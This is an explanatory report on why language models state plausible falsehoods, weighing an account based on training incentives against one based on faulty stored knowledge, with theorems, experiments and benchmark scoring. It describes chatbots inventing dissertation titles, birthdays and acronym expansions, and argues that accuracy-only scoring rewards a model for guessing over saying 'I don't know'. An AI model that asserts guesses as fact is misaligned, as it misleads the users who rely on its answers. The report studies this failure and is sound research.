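# Why language models hallucinate: training objectives or faulty stored knowledge

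## What hallucination is and what the two explanations claim

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false and written in the same fluent, assured tone. These false statements are usually called hallucinations.

In May 2025, three popular chatbots answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation without searching the web. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002), DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms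 for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The dissertation dates from 2001, and all three titles are wrong. Each is plausible for a machine learning dissertation, though, and none of the answers included an admission of ignorance.

Researchers explain hallucinations in two main ways. Some say the model's stored knowledge is faulty, either because the model never learned the relevant fact or because something later damaged what it had stored. Others say the model hallucinates because developers trained and scored it to produce a likely answer, whether or not it has a true one.

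### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the model so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

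p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Kalai and his co-authors questioned, has about 600 billion of them. Nobody labels the statements in the training text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. The model picks up facts as a by-product, since predicting well after "The capital of France is" requires parameters that favour "Paris".

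A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. In one form of fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example questions, using the same token-by-token method as in pretraining. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or an automatic check against an answer key. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and the reward for answering "I don't know" is important later in this report.

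A model with a search tool can read a web page before it answers. Without one, it can get facts only from its parameters. Whatever it holds about Kalai's dissertation is spread across numbers that also serve other purposes, rather than stored in a separate entry. Chance also affects the answer, because the program usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

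### What counts as a hallucination

From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This excludes gibberish, fiction that a user asked for, and guesses that the model marks as guesses.

Other writers define hallucination differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a statement as a hallucination when no training example supports it, even if it happens to be true. Under the definition used here, a lucky guess is a right answer, although the model may have reached it by a process no better than the one that produces errors. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a review across fourteen bibliographic databases and an audit of 103 publications, both of which found that the word is used inconsistently.

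There is a fairly settled distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with a text the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness errors with a news article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage.

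The subject here is factual errors that a model makes without a source text. This excludes mistakes in summarising a document and mistakes about the wording of the question itself. For example, when the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the correct answer is one. The model had the word in front of it and wasn't missing any fact about the world, but it processes tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard for it to count.

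An abstention is a response that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three invented an expansion, one of them a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. A reliable human assistant would have asked what the letters referred to. A response to a question with a single right answer can be right, wrong or an abstention. This is a simplification, since responses like "sometime in autumn" and "I would guess 30 September" fall somewhere in between.

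Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends partly on whether an abstention counts as a hallucination. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Müller and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. The proof defines hallucination as a mismatch between the model's output and a function that gives the true answer. Under that definition, "I don't know" would presumably also count as a hallucination, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

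A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, giving a probability of 90% to each of 100 answers and 30% to each of the other 100. If it is calibrated, about 90 of the first group and about 30 of the second are right.

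Calibration does not prevent hallucination. If the model in this example states all 200 answers without qualification, about 80 will be false, 10 from the confident batch and 70 from the doubtful one, even though its probabilities are well calibrated. If it abstains whenever the probability is below 50%, the falsehoods drop to 10, but it also withholds 30 correct answers. The probabilities can inform the decision to answer or abstain, but something else has to make it. Müller and colleagues note that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which the user does not see.

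### Two questions that are easy to merge

The dissertation example raises two separate questions of why the model did not have the right title and why, without it, the model gave a wrong title instead of abstaining. Much of the disagreement over hallucination comes from people answering one of these questions and thinking they have answered both.

Test results show that the questions are separate. OpenAI compares two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Judged by correct answers alone, the two models have about the same amount of knowledge, but the older one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

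*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, reports accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, separately from the hallucination rate, the share of wrong guesses among the questions for which the model does not have the answer. If we count every question not answered correctly as one the model could not answer, OpenAI's figures give a hallucination rate of about 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76) and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78). The models differ in many ways besides their readiness to abstain, so this comparison does not show what caused the difference. Some of o4-mini's small lead in accuracy may also come from lucky guesses.

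More direct evidence comes from telling a model the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues added a scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and put the questions to four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, even though their parameters, and therefore the facts stored in them, stayed the same.

Partial knowledge can make it harder for a model to abstain when it should. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer a question in the language. A model with some knowledge of Māori has the harder task of estimating how reliable that knowledge is, so it may be the one that gives a false answer.

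### The two explanations, and one more

The objective account holds that models hallucinate because training and scoring favour giving an answer over admitting ignorance. Its best-known proponents are Kalai and his co-authors. They first prove a lower bound on the errors a well-calibrated model will make after pretraining, even if its training text contains no mistakes. Fine-tuning could in principle remove those errors, but developers choose between models largely by accuracy, which gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess at an unknown birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In the example of the 200 questions, the model that answers everything scores 120 and ranks above the model that abstains when its confidence is below 50%, which scores 90. If each error loses a point, the abstaining model leads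 80 to 40. A model selected and tuned for accuracy will tend to guess, and on this view its guessing is competent behaviour under a bad scoring rule. The account best explains why a model asserts a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The storage account holds that models hallucinate because facts held in their parameters are damaged, missing or crowded out. A model has to fit an enormous number of facts into a finite number of parameters, and some may never be stored. Others may suffer interference, which is damage to one stored fact caused by learning another with a similar internal representation, as might happen with two chemists of the same surname. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, traces factual errors in part to how a model "captures, stores, and expresses factual knowledge", and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* holds that the design of current models limits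 how fully they can absorb facts. The storage account mainly addresses why the right answer is missing. It explains less about why the model answers anyway, since a gap in the parameters could just as well lead to "I don't know".

The two accounts are compatible so far, and one could hold that storage determines which questions a model gets wrong while the objective determines how it responds to them. Their defenders disagree about which matters more, particularly for facts that did appear in the training text. If a birthday never appeared there, the model's lack of it is not a storage fault. If it appeared once, in an obituary, a defender of the objective account will say that one mention gives a statistical learner little to go on, and a defender of the storage account will reply that a better memory would have kept it. Facts that appear many times and still come out wrong are harder for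 the objective account to explain, and Kalai and colleagues concede one such case. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on personal web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so Kalai and colleagues' lower bound gives no reason to expect many errors about them. Invented references have nevertheless been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that the network represents such titles poorly, which is very close to the storage account, and observe that a database of publication titles would be more reliable.

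According to the recognition account, models hallucinate because an internal check on whether they know something gives the wrong result. This competes with the objective account's explanation of why models fail to abstain, because it implies that a model disposed to decline unfamiliar questions could still answer one if it misclassifies the question as familiar.

### The dispute over the word

Calling a false answer from ChatGPT a "hallucination" suggests one kind of explanation, a malfunction. In psychiatry, the word means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, which implies that a normally working faculty has broken down. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023) traces engineers' use of the term to work on language processing and image enhancement in the 1980s.

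Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's falsehoods. They say a model cannot misperceive because it does not perceive anything, and that it produces false statements the same way it produces true ones, by estimating likely next words and picking among them. Live Science's *ChatGPT isn’t 'hallucinating' — it's just churning out BS* gives a popular version of the argument. They also object to "confabulation", which some writers prefer, because it suggests that the model fills gaps only when it errs. Their own word is "bullshit", which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and use for speech produced without concern for its truth.

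The proposed replacement term, "bullshit", is also disputed. On Frankfurt's view, as *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* summarises it, a bullshitter also intends to deceive the audience about what they are doing, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer by distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires the intention to deceive. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and tentative about the hard. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that the concept loses its point without a motive, since an actor rehearsing lines is also indifferent to their truth. He adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps a walker find north by tracking a magnetic field. For example, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare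 wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects both "hallucination" and "bullshit", arguing that models do not perceive, believe or intend.

The claim that a model produces true and false answers by the same process fits the objective account well, because it makes a false answer an ordinary product of a system working as its makers built it to. It does not refute the storage account. The procedure for picking the next token is the same in both cases, but the probabilities that go into it can be very different. After a question about the capital of France, nearly all the probability is on one answer, but after a question about an obscure birthday it may be spread thinly over hundreds of dates. If interference had damaged a stored fact, the same procedure would run with the probability on the wrong name. What differs inside the model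 is therefore an empirical question. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also went further than the evidence when they wrote that attempts to cure the problem by connecting models to real sources had failed. Müller and colleagues report that giving a model retrieved documents measurably reduces hallucination, though it does not remove it.

### What each account predicts

Three kinds of test can help to separate the accounts. Asking the same question many times shows whether the wrong answers vary, as Kalai's three birthdays did, or whether the same wrong answer recurs. But a falsehood that many web pages repeat will also recur, even with no damage to storage, and Müller and colleagues note that detectors that look for inconsistency between samples miss a model that is consistently wrong. Changing the reward while the model's knowledge stays fixed isolates the decision to answer, although in practice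 any further training alters the parameters and may disturb some facts. Repairing or adding facts while the reward stays fixed isolates the effect of stored knowledge. The table gives the predictions of each account in its pure form, which few researchers hold.

| Test | Objective account | Storage account | Recognition account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question many times | Wrong answers scatter over plausible alternatives, with few abstentions among them | Wrong answers scatter where the fact is missing; one wrong answer recurs where a similar fact has interfered | Whether the model abstains depends on how familiar the question seems; scatter among the answers is no guide |
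| Change the reward, hold knowledge fixed | Abstentions replace many false answers | Abstentions may replace false answers, but no lost fact returns | Gains stop where the check fails; beyond that point the model withholds right answers along with wrong ones |
| Repair or add knowledge | The model gets the added facts right and goes on guessing about everything else | False answers fall roughly in step with the facts repaired | False answers fall on the added facts; partial knowledge of a subject may trigger new ones |

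## The case that next-word prediction produces false statements

Text on the web contains mistakes, and a model that learns to imitate it will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues argue, in their *Nature* paper of April 2026 and the preprint of September 2025, that removing these mistakes from the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. They prove that a model trained on error-free text will still produce false statements if it predicts the text well and the text contains enough facts of a certain kind.

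Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave the first version of the proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a post reporting that a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because it had good reviews. A phone keyboard trained on many such posts does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same program writes whole posts of this kind by itself, it still predicts text as well as before, but nearly all of its posts will be false because no such person ate that lunch on that day.

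Models that never err are easy to build, so the proof cannot cover every model. A model could answer "I don't know" to everything, or copy out a random document from its error-free training text, but either would do badly at the pretraining task of matching the probabilities of the text as a whole. A perfect predictor would also avoid errors, because false statements have zero probability in error-free text, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theorems therefore cover models that predict well after learning from a large but finite sample.

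A theory of language models' errors should explain why they get dates wrong but rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. OpenAI's companion article compares two ways of labelling photographs of pets. With millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, no program can learn to predict them, however advanced, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date. Spelling is like telling cats from dogs in that a model can learn it from enough examples, while an obscure person's birthday is as hard to predict as a pet's.

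### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues' proof links writing to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is a valid output. Learning theory already explains a good deal about when yes-or-no classifiers make mistakes. The proof shows that any language model can serve as such a classifier, and that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier.

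The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, excluding gibberish, and divides it into valid statements V and errors E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which assigns zero probability to every statement in E. The model has a distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E, which is the chance that a statement drawn from the model is false.

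Next they set an imaginary test. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn with the probabilities in p, and the other half are errors, with every member of E equally likely. The model takes the test by means of its probabilities. It accepts a statement as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

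err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. If T is the set of statements the model classifies as valid, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the set's probability under the model and its probability in real text. If statements in T make up 70% of the model's output and 65% of real text, δ is 0.05.

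The theorem's proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. One is to accept a false statement. The test gives each false statement a weight of 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each one it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, so an accepted false statement adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model may also reject valid statements. Suppose that 30% of real text consists of statements the model rejects. These make up 15% of the test, and doubling that gives back 30%. Rejected statements must also make up 30% of the model's own output, give or take δ. Only a very small part of this output, at most |V|/|E|, can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false.

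The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, a model that must state one person's birthday, with no option to abstain and no information about the date, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

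If abstention is allowed, a model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. Its miscalibration, δ, is large because it puts all of its probability on a response that is rare in text that nearly always states the date. The theorem therefore allows a model that never errs, but such a model must be badly calibrated whenever the facts are hard to classify.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

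Whether the bound matters in practice depends on δ. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over text x from the training distribution. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs in that distribution.

Suppose that, after training, someone multiplies the probability of every statement in T by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If the model gives T too much probability, slightly lowering s reduces the cross-entropy, and if it gives T too little, slightly raising s does. So δ must be zero once training has reached a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, as a large network presumably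 is.

A small δ is easy to achieve, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. A small δ is also easy to check by comparing how often training samples and the model's own samples exceed the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated. The pretrained model's probabilities closely match its success rate, but the match is less close after reinforcement learning. This supports the theory only indirectly, because Kalai and Vempala's proof requires calibration over whole statements, which they note is different from calibration over four options.

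### Facts with no pattern

Theorem 1 shows that misjudgements lead to false statements, but it does not give the number of misjudgements. Theorem 3 does so for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. In this idealised setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally likely candidates. Each answer is independent of the others, so learning a thousand people's birthdays gives no clue to the next person's. Real text sometimes contains the answer and sometimes an abstention.

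The proof rests on what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick", which is to imagine that chance picks the answer to a question only after training has finished. This works for any question the training text never answered, because the trained model cannot depend on the answer. However the model has rated the candidate answers, its ratings are then no more accurate than a coin toss, with an expected error of one half. Theorem 1 doubles this error, which gives one. The rate of false statements is therefore at least about as high as the missing mass, the statistical term for the share of new text that would state a fact the training text never covered.

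Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Removing one example from the training text leaves no other copy of its fact if and only if that fact appeared once. The singleton rate therefore approximates how often one more example would contain a new fact.

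With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, Theorem 3 holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a fifth of the training examples state a birthday that appears nowhere else, so sr is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and N is 100 million. The second term is then 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. If δ is 0.03, at least about 15% of the model's responses are false.

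The third term allows for chance variation in sampling, and it shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. With 100,000, it is below zero, so it gives no information.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can train a calibrated model whose error rate in the birthday example is at most about 0.201. With a large sample, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a well-calibrated model can achieve.

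Theorem 3 uses the facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how many facts never appeared. Its proof does not show that models get the facts they saw once wrong. The model in the upper limit memorises every answer in its training text, including those that appeared once, and guesses only where it has seen no answer, so all of its errors concern absent facts. If a real model also loses facts it saw once, those errors add to the unavoidable ones, and the theorem does not explain them. The storage account could still explain them, since it concerns facts that were in the training text.

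Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the errors either. A calibrated model learns to answer "I don't know" to a given question as often as people do, and that frequency does not depend on whether the model has seen the answer.

Country capitals, by contrast, nearly all appear many times in a large body of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound allows a model to make no errors on them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. The same contrast exists among birthdays. Einstein's is on many pages, and models seldom get it wrong, while a private person's may appear in one obituary.

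Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think that much of the web appears only once. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text. The notes of public meetings, for example, also contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. In collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as the collection grows. More text may therefore cover more facts without lowering the singleton rate.

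### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026. To control how often each fact appeared in the training data, they drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They could set the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

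The first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb and generated 10,000 of its own. Each record gave an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

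This agrees with the theory in direction, but the slope is only half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and the theory subtracts it from that rate to get the lower bound on hallucination. At the top of the range, the bound can hold only if miscalibration was close to a half, which is far from perfect calibration. Miao and Kearns found that the numbers varied with the type of model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

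A bigram model chooses the genre by looking only at the director, so it can join the first half of one true record to the second half of another, even if it has seen both many times. Models that look further back memorised better and hallucinated less, although the relationship between hallucination and the singleton rate kept the same form. Some of the 50% therefore probably comes from the limits of the model rather than from missing facts.

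In their second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns used small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. They fine-tuned two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The detailed results are for the smallest model, T5-Small. At lower singleton rates, it again made fewer false statements, and it also learned faster.

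They then lowered the hallucination rate without changing the singleton rate, by deliberately making the model less calibrated. Late in the training of T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked to complete a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slightly without the repetition.

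The 40% figure is the best of the main results, not a typical one. Late repetition made hallucination worse in both GPT-2 models, which are early predecessors of ChatGPT. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10% in those models and made no difference to the final rate in the T5 models.

The way repetition works also limits its usefulness. Miao and Kearns suggest that it makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so when it writes freely it states them more often and makes fewer uncertain claims. They warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. Repetition would also do little for someone who asks about a birthday that was not among the repeated facts, which is consistent with the flat accuracy on direct questions. The experiment still supports the theory's claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer false statements.

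PNAS lists the article's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The initials and affiliations match those of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proposed the theory under test and whom Miao and Kearns thank for discussions. A replication by researchers without ties to Kalai and Vempala would carry more weight, though these ties are no reason to distrust the measurements.

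### How far the argument reaches

The theorems are informative for calibrated models, which in practice means pretrained models that have had no further training. Kalai and his co-authors call these base models and write in the preprint that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Fine-tuning stops rewarding a model for matching the probabilities of its training text, so δ can grow large enough that the theorems no longer imply false statements. The theorems therefore explain how false statements arise, but not why an assistant still makes them after training that could have removed them. To explain that, Kalai and his co-authors turn to the way developers score models.

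Giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that few of them are, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken, so more data does not help. A model that becomes less calibrated by inventing different dates will still be wrong unless it stops asserting dates it has not seen.

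Theorem 3, unlike Theorem 1, assumes that unseen facts have no pattern. This assumption fits birthdays well but many other facts poorly. For example, the year someone finished school helps predict her year of birth, and her name and employer help predict her nationality. With clues like these, the model judges unseen facts better than chance, and the unavoidable error falls below the singleton rate.

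Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) apply this point to scientific discovery in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A discovery is a true statement that was not in the training text. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and true ones are extremely rare, no learning method could discover anything. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but does not confirm or rule out. A model that draws from this frontier makes, on average, one discovery for every false statement if each candidate has an even chance of being true, and one for every nine false statements if the chance is one in ten.

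In experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, models learned to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. The researchers varied the singleton rate and counted how many correct answers the models recovered from data published after the models' knowledge cutoff. A higher singleton rate consistently led to more correct answers in both model families they tested. Training on data full of one-off facts seems to make a model spread probability over things it has not seen. Some of those things are true in materials science, but when a model guesses a person's birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are false.

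The theory also counts less against the storage account than Kalai and colleagues' emphasis on objectives might suggest, because Theorem 1 holds whatever causes the misjudgements. If interference has blurred two chemists with the same surname, the model will misjudge statements about them, and by the theorem those misjudgements lead to false statements just as they do for a birthday the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, which they class under "poor models". A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore makes the same prediction for both, and must be wrong at least half of the time if the two sentences are equally common. More text would not help, because the model cannot represent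 the difference between the two sentences.

Invented references belong in the same category, since titles recur too often in the training text for the singleton rate to explain the inventions. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a possible cause in their earlier paper. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it has learned.

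If that is right, Theorem 3 doesn't cover one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, and the training-objective account needs a storage fault to explain why the right title is missing. None of the work discussed here measures how many hallucinations in ordinary use involve facts that the training text never covered and how many involve facts that it covered well. Without that measurement, we can't tell from the bound alone which account explains more of them.

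### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, and does not involve calibration or rare facts.

Given a list of models, including each model at every stage of its training, and a list of all possible inputs, one can construct a "ground truth" that makes every model wrong about at least one input. This ground truth assigns one correct output to each input. The correct output for the first input is anything other than what the first model produces, the correct output for the second is anything other than what the second model produces, and so on. If the correct output for each input differs from the outputs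 of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. A single list of this kind can contain every language model now in existence, because they all finish their computations within a certain limit on running time.

This proof validly shows that no model can compute everything, but it has little bearing on false birthdays, because its ground truth is defined only to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues reply that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. But the result implies only that every model will get some questions wrong, and those may be questions that nobody asks. A model could even fail on infinitely many inputs, such as all those longer than a million characters, without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger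 version of the theorem but argues that the failures can still be vanishingly rare.

To support OpenAI's reply that models can abstain, the preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate. It looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The same reply covers questions that are too hard for any computer, since a program can decline when asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key.

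The two sides define hallucination differently. The proof by Xu and colleagues counts an abstention as a hallucination unless the ground truth is itself an abstention. The 2025 version allows several acceptable outputs for each input, but it shows only that there is some choice of acceptable outputs for which every model fails. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every input, a model that always abstained would never fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that refusing "reveals incompleteness". That is true, but refusing does not produce a false statement. OpenAI is therefore right that hallucination, in the sense used here, is avoidable.

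The system with the database and the calculator is almost useless as an assistant, though, and a more useful one has to risk more false statements. The preprint cites theoretical work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An assistant that answers many questions and seldom states a falsehood has to abstain selectively. The better it can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot, the fewer right answers it gives up by abstaining.

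## The case that scoring and fine-tuning teach models to guess

Developers could use fine-tuning to remove the false statements that remain after pretraining, by teaching the assistant to answer "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models take roughly this approach, ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Fine-tuning removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but assistants still invent birthdays and dissertation titles.

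Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because guessing raises a model's score on most of them. Other writers blame fine-tuning more directly. They argue that it trains models to imitate answers the models do not know, or that the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Under this binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Every question has at least one answer that would earn the point, so the probabilities that each candidate is right must add up to at least 1. If the list of candidates is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores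 zero.

Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that a model that can search the web has the same incentive to guess, because some searches will not turn up an answer. The incentive would remain even if a model knew exactly how uncertain it was, as in the earlier example of the 200 questions.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

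q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = (1 + L)q − L

The expected score from answering is above zero only if q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model should therefore answer when q exceeds that threshold and abstain otherwise. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by giving it when L is 1, but loses 0.6 points when L is 3.

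Examiners can get the same effect without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scoring rule for L = 3.

Kalai and colleagues trace this approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify an input. Some exams, such as India's JEE, also deduct points for errors, as the American SAT used to. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same expression for a model whose training reward includes a fixed penalty.

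To apply the rule, a model must estimate q, its chance of being correct. A model that estimates q at 95% when the true figure is 40% will follow the rule and still state many falsehoods, which is the failure the recognition account describes.

### What the influential benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed the ten benchmarks behind four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks and have three in common. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own benchmark.

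| Benchmark | What it tests | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | The correct choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | The correct choice | None |
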